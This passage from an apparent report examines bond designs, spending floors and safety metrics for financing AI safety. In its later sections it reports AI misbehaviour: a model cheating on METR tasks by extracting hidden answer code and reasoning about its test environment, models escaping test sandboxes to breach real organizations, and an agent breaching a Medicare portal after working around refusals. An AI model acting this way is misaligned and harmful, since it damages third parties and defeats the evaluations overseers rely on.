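Customers who will pay more for safer AI put pressure on developers that doesn't depend on debt at all. In the October 2026 model from *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, the provider first chooses how much to invest in safety, then negotiates an access fee with each business that uses its AI. Each business can add safety training of its own, and the businesses then compete for consumers. A business's cost per unit of output is

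c = a + b/N^β

Here, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b sets the cost of accidents, N is the effective amount of safety training data, and β measures how quickly more data prevents accidents. The effective amount is N = k + (n + 1)^ρ, where k is the business's own data and n is the provider's. The provider's data is usually less relevant to any one business, but every business benefits from it.

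For example, let a be 0.2, b be 0.4, and both β and ρ be 0.5. With no safety data, N is 1 and the cost is 0.6. If the provider adds 99 units of data, N rises to 10 and the cost falls to 0.33. If a business instead adds 99 units of its own data, N rises to 100 and its cost falls to 0.24, but its competitors gain nothing.

Competition spurs the businesses to invest, but the provider may still invest less than would be best for the industry because it collects only part of the benefit through its fees. Suppose a safety improvement would cost the provider $10 million and save ten customers $1.5 million each. If the provider could recover half of the savings through higher fees, it would collect only $7.5 million, so it wouldn't make the improvement.

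A loan penalty above $2.5 million would change the decision here. The small sums in a performance-linked loan might therefore affect decisions that are already close, even though they can't cover the cost of delaying a flagship model. Very strict safety rules, by contrast, could drive the provider out of the market.

The paper covers limited failures, such as toxic output or a travel agency's chatbot giving unqualified legal advice, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. Customers notice a chatbot that embarrasses them and can pay for a better one. They have much less reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would mostly harm other people, and a small change in the developer's interest rate doesn't create one.

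### Bonds that pay out after a disaster

Other kinds of bond address disasters more directly. Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini (2026) propose AI risk bonds. A related idea is to adapt catastrophe bonds, which insurers have sold since the 1990s to cover hurricanes and earthquakes, for AI. Investors in a catastrophe bond can lose their principal, the money they put in, even if no borrower defaults. The terms below illustrate how one could work for AI and don't come from a published proposal.

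1. A developer arranges $1 billion of cover for three years through a special-purpose vehicle.
2. Investors pay the $1 billion principal to the vehicle, which keeps it in short-term government debt. The developer can't spend it.
3. Each year the investors receive the interest on the government debt, plus a premium that the developer pays.
4. The trigger is a finding by an independent panel that the developer's models caused more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident.
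5. The vehicle then pays a compensation fund. The payout rises from zero at $1 billion of damage to the full principal at $5 billion.
6. The investors get back whatever remains after three years.

If the damage is L billion dollars, and L is between 1 and 5, the payout is (L − 1)/4 billion dollars. An incident that causes $3 billion of damage would send $500 million to the victims, and the investors would lose half their principal.

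The premium would put a price on the developer's risk. Suppose investors think the bond has a 1% chance each year of losing everything. Their expected loss is $10 million a year, and if they charge three times that for bearing the risk, the premium is $30 million. If they think the chance is 2%, the premium rises to $60 million. The extra percentage point of risk would cost the developer $30 million a year, compared with $2.5 million for a 25-basis-point step-up on a bond of the same size. With $20 billion of cover, it would cost $600 million a year, more than the four-week delay.

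The investors would also have good reason to monitor the developer, because they gain nothing if its sales double and have no chips to seize after an accident. But once the bond is sold, its premium is normally fixed, so a developer that became careless in the second year would not pay more until it needed new cover. With one-year bonds, the premium would adjust sooner, but the bonds would have to be sold more often.

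A payout that covers the developer's own legal bills also makes accidents cheaper for the developer. The contract could instead pay victims on top of whatever the developer owes them, but few companies would voluntarily buy protection that benefits only other people. A government would probably have to require the cover, perhaps as a condition of releasing the most capable models, and someone would need to check that developers bought enough of it.

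A developer could also sell such a bond directly and spend the principal. If the bond were triggered, the developer would owe the principal to the compensation fund instead of to the investors. This would fund the developer without shielding it from the cost of an accident. But a disaster could bankrupt the developer just when it had to pay the fund, which is the reason for locking the money in a separate vehicle.

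Both versions need a trigger that people can establish quickly and the developer can't easily dispute. Wind speeds and earthquake magnitudes are comparatively easy to measure, but if criminals used a model to attack a hospital, the panel would have to decide how much of the damage they would have done without the model. Investors also have few past AI disasters to estimate the odds from, so they might charge every developer a high premium, whatever its safety record.

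An investor who considered only financial returns would charge nothing extra for the risk that AI kills everyone, because nobody would be left to collect. As thezvi remarks, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically in that case. The same investor would charge a great deal for the risk of a smaller accident that the developer and its lenders survived.

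## Whether earmarked money raises safety spending

Suppose a developer plans to spend $400 million on safety work next year. It sells a $300 million safety bond and assigns the proceeds to interpretability research and outside testing that it had already budgeted for. That frees $300 million of its own cash, which it spends on training its next model. The developer has followed the contract, and an auditor would confirm it, but safety spending is still $400 million.

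Money is fungible, meaning one dollar can replace another, so the bond causes no work that would not have happened anyway, and its additionality is zero. A spending floor like the one in the combined bond would set the minimum at $700 million here.

| | No bond | Bond without a floor | Bond with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety work from the developer's own cash | $400 million | $100 million | $400 million |
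| Safety work from the bond | $0 | $300 million | $300 million |
| Total safety work | $400 million | $400 million | $700 million |
| Own cash freed for training | $0 | $300 million | $0 |

The example assumes that the developer could afford its plan without the bond. A startup with no other lenders might have to cancel the work, and then the bond could add as much as $300 million to safety spending. Anthropic, with more than $200 billion in cash, is not in that position.

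### What green bonds have paid for

Nobody has sold an AI safety bond, but green bonds have existed long enough to test whether earmarks change what borrowers do. In *Green Bonds*, Lam and Wurgler (2024) traced the money that 86 US corporate issuers and 109 US municipal issuers, such as water authorities and school districts, raised with their first green bonds, and compared each project it funded with the issuer's earlier ones. They chose first bonds because issuers have the most reason to use those to fund something new. Records were complete for 60 of the corporate bonds, worth $33 billion, and 95 of the municipal bonds, worth about $8.6 billion.

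| Use of the money | Corporate | Municipal |
|---|---|---|
| Repaying ordinary debt | 30% | 45% |
| Buying a green asset from another owner | 3% | 2% |
| Expanding a project already under way | 32% | 26% |
| New project of a kind the issuer had funded before | 33% | 25% |
| New project with a green feature that was new to the issuer | 2% | 2% |

The biotech company Amgen is one of the few examples in the bottom row. It put part of its first green bond into a pilot program to replace its sales staff's gas-powered cars with electric ones. The chip maker ADI is more typical. It promoted its bond as paying for a new headquarters with a high green-building rating, but one of its Irish buildings already had the same rating.

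The 2% figure is easy to overinterpret, because a familiar project can still be additional. If a utility with ten wind farms could build an eleventh only because of a green bond, Lam and Wurgler would not count the eleventh as novel. A company might also have paid for a novel project without a green bond. Lam and Wurgler state that the bonds don't cause the projects, since "money is fungible" and most issuers can raise funds in other ways. The refinancing figures are more informative, because a bond that repays old debt provides no money for new work.

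Lam and Wurgler know of no allegation that any issuer in their sample misused its proceeds. Like the developer in the example, the issuers appear to have done what they promised, but the promises required very little change.

Investors didn't seem to pay more for green bonds that funded novel projects. Lam and Wurgler matched green municipal bonds with ordinary bonds that the same issuer sold on the same day. In 13 of 20 offerings the yields were identical, and in the rest the differences were trivial and unrelated to how novel the project was. Green bond funds didn't favor the more novel projects either. A developer whose safety bond funded research that wouldn't otherwise happen might therefore get no better price than one that refinanced old research.

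### Whether the borrowers became cleaner

Flammer (2020), in *Corporate Green Bonds*, paired each company that issued a green bond with a similar company, in the same country and industry, that issued an ordinary bond in the same year. The green issuers' company-wide carbon emissions fell afterwards, and their environmental ratings rose.

Flammer doesn't attribute this to the money. Among public companies, the average green bond raised $0.26 billion, less than 1% of the average issuer's $33.5 billion in assets. She interprets the bond as a credible signal from companies already committed to cutting emissions, since it restricts their spending and certification takes effort.

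*Green versus Conventional Corporate Debt* (Cortina, Raddatz and colleagues, 2025) finds a much larger difference. It compares 6,412 green bonds and loans with about 121,000 conventional ones from 2012 to 2023. Four years after green borrowing, companies' carbon intensity (emissions divided by income) had fallen by about 50%, while after conventional borrowing it stayed flat or rose. The paper estimates that the reductions following green debt issued between 2018 and 2023 could total 4.5 to 5.7 billion tonnes by 2025, or 12% to 15% of one year's global energy emissions.

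Two features of the study limit what designers of a safety bond can learn from it. It measures carbon intensity, and a company that halves its carbon intensity while doubling its income emits as much as before. Cortina and colleagues also count sustainability-linked debt as green, so their result can't separate the effect of an earmark from the effect of an interest rate linked to performance.

Aswani and Rajgopal (2025) find no evidence that companies, including high emitters, cut emissions after issuing green bonds, according to the literature review in *The carbon footprint of green bonds* (Pyrgiotakis, Sette and Diaz-Rio Varez, 2025). By contrast, Cortina and colleagues attribute most of the total reduction they find to large emitters. The results may differ partly because one is for emissions and the other is for emissions per dollar of income.

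Pyrgiotakis and colleagues think the disagreement arises because researchers look at whole companies even though the bonds fund single projects. They collected project data for 280 green bonds that European companies announced between 2017 and 2023. For each €1 million invested, the average bond's projects emitted about 27 tonnes of carbon dioxide and avoided about 271 tonnes.

The savings from projects like these can be too small to notice in a company's total emissions. In the sample, green bond proceeds averaged 3% of the issuer's size. A €300 million bond with average results would avoid about 81,000 tonnes, or 1.6% of the total for a company that emits 5 million tonnes. If the bond pays for a wind farm, much of the saving occurs at other companies' power plants, so it may never appear in the issuer's figures.

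When Pyrgiotakis and colleagues repeated the analysis for whole companies, emissions fell after they issued green bonds, but only among smaller issuers. In the project data, larger issuers had avoided more emissions per euro. None of the best performers at the project level were among the best at the company level.

The studies also choose different comparisons:

| Study | What the researchers measured | What they compared it with | Finding |
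|---|---|---|---|
| Lam and Wurgler | Use of the proceeds | The issuer's own earlier projects | 2% went to clearly novel projects |
| Flammer | The whole company's emissions | Similar companies that sold ordinary bonds | Emissions fell |
| Cortina and colleagues | The whole company's emissions per dollar of income | Conventional borrowing | Up to 50% lower |
| Pyrgiotakis and colleagues | Emissions avoided by the funded projects | A world without the projects | Avoided emissions were ten times the projects' own |

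None of these comparisons shows what the same company would have done without the bond. If two utilities have identical records but one has privately decided to close a coal plant, that utility is more likely to sell a green bond, and its emissions will fall when the plant closes. A researcher who matched the two on their past records would find lower emissions at the green bond issuer, even though the bond did not cause the reduction.

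Project data have the opposite problem. Pyrgiotakis and colleagues subtract any finance a project already had, which deals with some refinancing, but they still compare the wind farm with no wind farm. If the utility would have built it anyway with ordinary debt, the bond didn't cause the 271 tonnes, even though they are real.

The signaling explanation is the most favorable one for a safety bond that the evidence supports reasonably well. A developer that sold such a bond might turn out to be more careful than its rivals, which customers or regulators could find useful to know, but that wouldn't show that the bond had paid for any extra research.

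### Why the problem is harder for AI

A wind farm is easy to tell from a gas plant, but a lot of AI safety work looks the same as product development. Training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do something its user didn't want, but it also makes the model easier to sell, so the developer would do much of this training without a safety budget. If the developer could charge the work to a safety bond, it could spend all the proceeds without changing its plans.

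The contract's list of eligible categories can exclude work done mainly for a product, but someone must still classify the mixed cases. Suppose the developer in the opening example spends $8 billion on research and development, of which $400 million is clearly safety work and $600 million serves safety and capability equally. If it classifies half of the mixed work as safety, its reported safety spending rises to $700 million and it meets the floor without doing any additional safety work.

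Anthropic has published some of the few figures that show how a developer separates safety work from capability work. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* reports that about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety. The share was 12% for research carried out by AI itself. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it counted work that served safety and capability equally as capability work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds the company's caveat that some safety research depends more on people than on chips.

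These figures can't yet serve as a baseline for a bond. They cover one week, and a developer could choose a week when few safety jobs were running. They also give safety's share of research computing but no dollar amount. Gan attributes 73% of computing costs to uses other than paying customers. If all of that were research, safety would receive about 4% of the company's total computing. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let independent evaluators monitor such measures. A year of figures checked by those evaluators would be a much better baseline.

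Safety headcounts are even less certain. For Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a Bloomberg columnist asked the business intelligence firm Glass.ai to search LinkedIn and other public sources for safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It found 373 among more than 11,000 employees, or about 3%. xAI didn't reply, and the other three said the estimates were too low but declined to supply their own. Anthropic said that safety is part of every key team's work. That may well be true, but then an auditor couldn't measure safety spending by looking up one department's budget.

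Better records would help. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job on its chips, so that the public can see how much computing goes to capability research. They consider the basic version of their method too weak to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would put companies under heavy pressure to cheat. With stronger audits, they think the error could stay at around 6%. If that means six percentage points of a company's computing, it is as large as the whole share that Anthropic reported for safety. The error might be smaller for a developer that volunteered for a safety bond, since it would have less reason to cheat than one under a compulsory slowdown.

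### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI's best-known safety promise failed partly because nobody had defined it. In July 2023 the company created a Superalignment team, led by its cofounder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. OpenAI said the team's work would add to its existing safety work, but gave no figure for the latter. It also expected many other teams to contribute, so the computing they used might have counted toward the 20%.

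Less than a year later, Sutskever and Leike had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded their team of about 25 people. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team had never received anything close to 20%. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. These sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions, but Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The sources disagreed about whether the shortage existed from the start or grew worse after the board's failed attempt to remove chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023.

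One source told Kahn that nobody had explained to the team how to calculate the 20%. The figure might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or a small share for three years and most of the total in the fourth. The table applies these readings to an assumed stock of 100,000 chips running day and night.

| Reading of the pledge | Chip-hours owed in the first year | Chip-hours owed over four years |
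|---|---|---|
| 20% in every year | 175 million | 701 million |
| 5% in every year | 44 million | 175 million |
| 1% to 2% a year for three years, then the rest | 9 million to 18 million | 175 million |

Tech Brew, summarizing an investigation by The New Yorker, reports that the team received around 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. That would clearly breach the pledge if OpenAI owed 20%, or even 5%, in the first year. If the pledge was back-loaded, however, it allowed such a small initial share, and OpenAI has until July 2027 to deliver the rest.

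A bond contract would have had to settle these questions before anyone lent money. For the same assumed stock of chips, it might have read:

> From 1 October 2023 to 30 September 2027, the Issuer shall supply at least 43 million Reference Accelerator-Hours in each quarter to research on the control of superintelligent AI. These hours are in addition to those stated in Schedule 1, which the Issuer supplied to its existing safety work in the quarter ending 30 June 2023 and shall continue to supply. Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, an independent auditor shall report to all bondholders the hours supplied. Closing or reorganizing a research team does not reduce the hours owed.

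Because reference hours adjust for a chip's speed, the old hardware would have counted for less. The schedule would have given the promise the baseline it lacked. Bondholders would have learned of a shortfall by 30 January 2024, almost four months before Kahn's article, while the team still existed.

The clause still depends on OpenAI describing its research honestly. The company could have met it by counting training it wanted for its products as research on control.

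### Ways to game the earmark

The developer with the $400 million plan could game its bond in at least five ways.

| Method | What the developer does | Real increase over the plan | Contract term that limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refinancing | Assigns the $300 million to research it finished last year | $0 | Only work after the sale counts |
| Relabelling | Moves $300 million of mixed work into the safety category | $0 | One written definition for both the baseline and later spending |
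| Cutting the baseline | Lowers its plan to $250 million just before the sale, so the floor is $550 million | $150 million | A baseline no lower than the average of the previous three years |
| Charging overheads | Charges 15% of a $2 billion administrative bill to safety, up from 5% | $100 million | The same overhead percentage as in the baseline |
| Spending early, then cutting | Spends $700 million this year and $100 million next year, after planning $400 million in each | $0 over two years | A floor that outlasts the bond's spending period |

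Refinancing is harmless if the spending floor works. If the developer must spend $700 million on new safety work this year, it doesn't matter which invoices it assigns to the bond. The floor accounts for nearly all of the contract's effect on safety spending, and a developer could make the same promise in an ordinary bond with no earmark. The earmark adds a list of permitted work and a report on it, which are useful mainly for checking that the developer has met the floor.

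Accountants have plenty of experience with the overheads and the timing. Relabelling is much harder to stop, because identifying it requires a judgment about research and because a developer can do it without intending to deceive. Researchers who hear that safety projects now have money will naturally describe their work as safety work. The auditor should therefore apply the definition to a sample of projects from before and after the bond sale. If 30% of similar projects counted as safety work before and 60% do now, the developer has probably changed its labels.

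### Setting the floor

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* proposes a 25% tax credit for safety research. To avoid paying for work already planned, it includes a "maintenance of effort" rule, under which a developer qualifies only if it spends more on such research than in the previous year. The developer would also have to publish its findings, which would let outsiders judge whether the research was worth subsidizing.

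The rule is easy to administer because it needs only two years of accounts, but has weaknesses that a bond shouldn't copy. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* gives the example of a developer whose $40 million of qualifying research earns a $10 million credit. If the credit applies to the whole $40 million, a developer that spent $39 million the year before would gain $10 million by spending $1 million more. A developer could also cut its research from $400 million to $200 million, raise it to $300 million the next year, and qualify while spending less than before the cut.

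Growth is a bigger problem, because a developer could beat its previous year's spending without making safety any more of a priority. If computing doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, a safety team with a constant 5% share would have four times as much computing after a year. Using a three-year average as the baseline protects against a sudden cut but makes this problem worse. If safety spending had gone from $100 million to $200 million to $400 million, the baseline would be only $233 million.

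OpenAI's pledge was a fixed quota because it covered only the computing the company had secured by July 2023. At Gan's growth rate, the full 20% of that computing would be 5% of the company's total after one year and 1.25% after two.

The floor could instead be a percentage of the developer's research budget. The developer with the $8 billion budget normally spends 5% of it, or $400 million, on safety, and the bond would raise that to $700 million, or 8.75%. The table shows what different floors would require if the budget changed before the developer spent the money.

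| | Budget falls to $4 billion | Budget stays at $8 billion | Budget doubles to $16 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety spending without the bond, at 5% | $200 million | $400 million | $800 million |
| Fixed floor of $700 million | $700 million | $700 million | $700 million |
| Floor of 8.75% | $350 million | $700 million | $1.4 billion |
| Floor of 5% plus $300 million | $500 million | $700 million | $1.1 billion |

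The fixed floor has no effect on a developer that doubles in size, but requires an extra $500 million from one that is shrinking. The 8.75% floor adds $600 million in the good year and $150 million in the bad one. Setting the floor at the developer's usual percentage plus the amount of the bond adds $300 million in every case, so a contract should normally use that floor.

A percentage floor creates one more way to cheat, since the developer can shrink the budget that the percentage applies to. It might record a training run as a cost of serving customers, or move it to a joint venture. Using total computing capacity as the base would make this harder, because the developer would have to hide chips. The 5% also depends on the assumption that the developer would have kept its safety share constant, which nobody can check. Its managers may have been planning to double or halve it.

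A high enough spending floor avoids having to guess what the developer would have spent anyway. Gan cites a call by Bengio and colleagues (2024) for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, which would be about $2.7 billion for this developer. A company spending 5% would be very unlikely to raise that to a third on its own, so nearly all the increase would count as additional. But few developers would agree to such a floor to get a $300 million bond.

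### Paying for safety research or paying for a standard

Funders could also change what the developer has to do to get the money. *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation* summarizes a model, developed with Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu, of developers racing to be first with an advanced AI system. Each developer divides its resources between safety and performance. The summary compares three ways an outsider could intervene: making inputs cheaper for safety research only, subsidizing all spending by developers whose plans meet a safety threshold, and penalizing those that fall short of it.

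All three generally promote safety better than subsidized computing that developers can use as they like. But the subsidy and the penalty that depend on the threshold can produce significantly more safety than making safety research cheaper, at a significantly lower cost.

A simplified calculation, separate from that model, helps explain why. Suppose the developer with the $8 billion budget always spends 5% of whatever money it has on safety, and an outsider offers it a grant.

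| Offer | Cost to the outsider | Resulting safety work |
|---|---|---|
| $300 million to spend on anything | $300 million | $415 million |
| $300 million for safety research only | $300 million | $415 million |
| A 25% discount on all safety research | $133 million | $533 million |
| $300 million, but only if safety work reaches $700 million | $300 million | $700 million |

Restricting the $300 million to safety makes no difference because the developer was going to spend more than that on safety anyway. The developer treats the money as an addition to its overall budget and spends 5% of it, or $15 million, on extra safety work. The discount raises safety spending more because it makes each additional project cheaper. With the conditional payment, the developer still has $7.6 billion for everything else, so accepting costs it nothing. The outsider could probably ask for more than $700 million,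 since the developer might give up some of its other research to get the payment.

An ordinary safety bond resembles the offer of $300 million for safety research only, except that the developer has to repay the money. Adding a spending floor makes the bond resemble the conditional payment. In the Trager and Emery-Xu model, the certifier audits developers' spending plans against the threshold, which is similar to how an auditor would check a spending floor.

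But lenders have very little to offer in return. Even a discount of 5 basis points, far more than sustainability labels now earn in Europe, would save the developer only $150,000 a year on a $300 million bond. No company would do $300 million of extra safety work for that, so only developers that already wanted to spend the money would accept a real floor.

The summary suggests one reason developers might agree to strict terms anyway. Each might prefer that everyone be careful, but not want to be the only careful one. A penalty on all of them could then leave them all better off. A bond binds only the company that sells it, so it can't solve that problem unless competitors accept the same terms at the same time.

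A floor could still matter to a developer that now intends to spend the money but might change its mind in two years. Suppose its managers plan $700 million of safety work but would cut it to $400 million if a competitor released a better model. A $700 million floor would then add $300 million to what they would otherwise have spent, even though it adds nothing to their plan. OpenAI's leaders may have been sincere in July 2023. If so, a floor could have added most of the difference between the 20% they promised and the 1% or 2% that the team reportedly received.

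## Whether safety can be measured well enough to set an interest rate

An auditor can check a spending floor by counting dollars and chip-hours. Lenders who link an interest rate to safety need a measure of safety itself, one reliable enough that a developer pays more interest for behaving worse, not for being unlucky or keeping honest records.

Performance-linked debt developed around greenhouse gas emissions, which are much easier to measure than AI safety. According to BloombergNEF's *Sustainability-Linked Bonds Have Long Road to Drive Impact*, issuers have tied about 69% of sustainability-linked bonds, by value, to emissions cuts.

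### What carbon has and AI safety lacks

Companies report greenhouse gases in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that puts methane and carbon dioxide on one scale. Thousands of organizations follow the accounting standards of the Greenhouse Gas Protocol. Exponential Roadmap Initiative's *Key requirements of the GHG Protocol Corporate Standard* (2025) lists the binding rules. A company must choose one method of deciding which operations count as its own and apply it at every level. It must also choose a base year with verifiable data, and recalculate that year's emissions after a significant sale, purchase or outsourcing. If a steelmaker emitted 5 million tonnes in its base year and then sold a plant responsible for 1 million, it would restate the base year as 4 million, so the sale wouldn't bring it closer to a reduction target.

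Carbon accountants agree on measuring emissions in tonnes, but they still disagree about how to count them. GHG Protocol (2026) received nearly 1,100 responses to a consultation on emissions from purchased electricity, which differed on how companies should count the renewable energy they buy, and it is now exploring several reporting methods. It also plans to merge its corporate standards with the International Organization for Standardization's and to consult on the result in the second quarter of 2027.

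AI safety has no standard unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide. If one developer's model breaks into a government website and another's gives a patient dangerous medical advice, there is no accepted formula for adding the two together or deciding which is worse. Emissions also cause harm directly, since a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet about equally whoever emits it. Anything a lender could count at an AI developer is less directly connected to the harm.

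| What the rate follows | Example | What a good result shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures completed | Every model passed the published tests before release | The developer did what it promised | Whether the procedure prevents harm |
| Test scores | The model refused 98% of dangerous requests | How the model behaved on those requests | How it behaves with real users, or on requests that nobody thought to test |
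| Incidents | No break-ins to outside systems this year | Nobody found and reported one | How many went unnoticed, and how likely a much worse one is |

### Test scores

Test scores look precise, but they can depend heavily on the scoring rules. In June, METR (2026), an independent organization that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the result in three ways:

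| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. They measure capability, not safety, but anyone scoring a safety test would face similar choices. If a loan had required extra safeguards for models with a time horizon above 50 hours, whether GPT-5.6 Sol needed them would have depended on how cheating was scored.

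A safety score can also rise because a model has become more capable. *Safetywashing* (2024), a meta-analysis covering dozens of models, found that many safety benchmarks correlate highly with models' general capabilities and with the computing power used to train them. A developer whose interest rate followed one of these benchmarks could earn a discount by training a bigger model. Some tests developed since then may be better, but a lender should check any benchmark for this correlation before putting it in a contract. The lender could correct for capability by comparing the developer's model only with equally capable ones. If those usually score 80 and the developer's scores 82, the developer should get credit for two points.

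Models may behave differently when they recognize a test, and METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment. METR also warns that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection. Under performance-linked debt, lenders would lower the developer's interest rate in response to the same result.

### Too few disasters to learn from

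Lenders could ignore tests and wait to see whether anything terrible happens. The trouble is that a bond doesn't last long enough. Suppose a developer has the same probability p of causing a disaster each year, and the years are independent. The chance of n years without a disaster is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest value of p that a clean record can't exclude at 95% confidence is the one that would produce such a record 5% of the time:

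(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a five-year bond matured without a disaster, its holders could rule out, at 95% confidence, only yearly disaster probabilities above about 45% (1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45).

| Years without a disaster | Highest yearly probability that the record can't exclude |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |

Excluding a yearly probability above 1% would take about 300 years.

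The record is just as poor a way to tell a safe developer from a lucky one. If one developer has a 1% chance of disaster each year and another has a 5% chance, their chances of getting through five years without a disaster are 95% and 77%. A lender that started with no idea which was safer, and then saw one of them go five years without a disaster, would be only 55% sure that it had picked the safer one.

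Pooling developers helps a little, since ten developers with five clean years each provide 50 years of experience, which lowers the limit to about 6%. But that figure is an average across developers, so it can't justify charging one more than another. It also holds only if the risk stays constant, and a developer will have replaced its models many times before a five-year bond matures.

The alternative is to count something that happens more often. A typical target might be a 25% cut in serious incidents. A developer that averages 40 incidents a year and changes nothing has about a 6% chance of recording 30 or fewer by luck. If it averages four a year, it has a 43% chance of recording three or fewer. A developer that did lower its average from four to three would still miss the target in 35% of years. A count becomes reliable only when incidents are common, and the common ones are mostly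 minor. No one knows how well minor incidents predict catastrophic ones.

### The penalty for looking

An incident count also depends on how hard the developer looks for incidents. Suppose Developer A has 50 incidents in a year and detects 20% of them, while Developer B has 20 and detects 80%. A reports 10 and B reports 16. A lender that priced its loans on reported incidents would charge B more, although B is safer, and either company could lower its count by cutting its monitoring budget.

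Two disclosures in 2026 show that this problem is real. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later Anthropic began to review its own cybersecurity tests, in which a model tries to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The review covered 141,006 test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in some of them Claude models had reached the open internet and broken into the real systems of three organizations. The earliest incidents dated from April, and neither of the two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed.

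OpenAI carried out a similar review after the Hugging Face attack, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The company found that in June one of its agents, while researching medical spending, had broken into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

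| | Anthropic's three breaches | OpenAI's Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | From April | 19 June |
| Developer knew by | 24 July | 12 August |
| Developer notified the victims | 27 July | 10 September |
| Public announcement | 30 July | 24 September |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay and said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

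If both companies had held safety-linked loans with an observation date of 30 June and results due on 15 July, they could honestly have certified that they knew of none of these incidents. The developers found the evidence only by going back through their records. Anthropic says it began its review because of OpenAI's disclosure. If each incident had raised the interest rate, both companies would have had a small financial reason not to review old runs.

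The draft loan clause described earlier is meant to avoid this by measuring how promptly the developer reports incidents, with a limit of 72 hours from discovery. Anthropic might well have met that limit even though it reported three months after the first breach. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell the Australian government, but that delay alone wouldn't break the clause, which requires a report only to the lenders' Checker, not to victims. And if OpenAI had never reviewed its old runs, the 72 hours would never have started. The clause also needs a duty to search for incidents.

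The percentage of serious incidents reported on time is also unreliable when there are few incidents. A developer that reported one of three incidents late would score 67% and fail the draft's 80% threshold. The contract should count late reports instead.

Lenders would have to settle what counts as an incident, too. Anthropic's disclosure covers three incidents, but six test runs caused them, and a malicious software package that one model published ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. Anthropic regards the breaches as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since it had told the models that they had no internet access. Under a contract that counted only alignment failures, it could have argued that there were none. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact of the Medicare breach relatively minor because the portal held only aggregate statistics. That breach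 would probably not have counted under a threshold based on financial damage either. Yet the agent had worked around repeated refusals, which is behavior a safety indicator should detect.

### Ways to game a linked rate

In Barbalau and Zeni's model, manipulation is a single quantity with a single cost. A real developer would have several methods to choose from.

1. **Easy indicators.** A developer that already has a documented need on file for 97% of its sensitive accounts can offer 98% as its target. It could also propose something nearly irrelevant, such as the share of staff who have taken a safety course.
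2. **Teaching to the test.** A developer can train its model on the test questions or on close copies. The model then refuses all 1,000 dangerous requests in the test and still answers reworded versions. Secret questions that change every year make this harder, but they also make one year's score harder to compare with the next.
3. **Moving risky work elsewhere.** A developer can hand dangerous experiments to a company that the contract doesn't cover. Anthropic's breaches involved test environments supplied by Irregular, an outside company. The draft loan clause covers subsidiaries and joint ventures but not contractors, so a developer could argue that accidents at a contractor don't count. The definition should include anyone who runs the developer's unreleased models on its behalf.
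4. **Timing releases.** A developer can finish the year with a clean record and release an untested model on 1 January. Yearly observation dates limit the benefit, because the release counts against the following year. But the combined bond described earlier has its last observation date at the end of year four, so the developer could behave as it liked in year five without paying for it. The bond needs a final check, with any penalty added to the sum that the developer repays at maturity.

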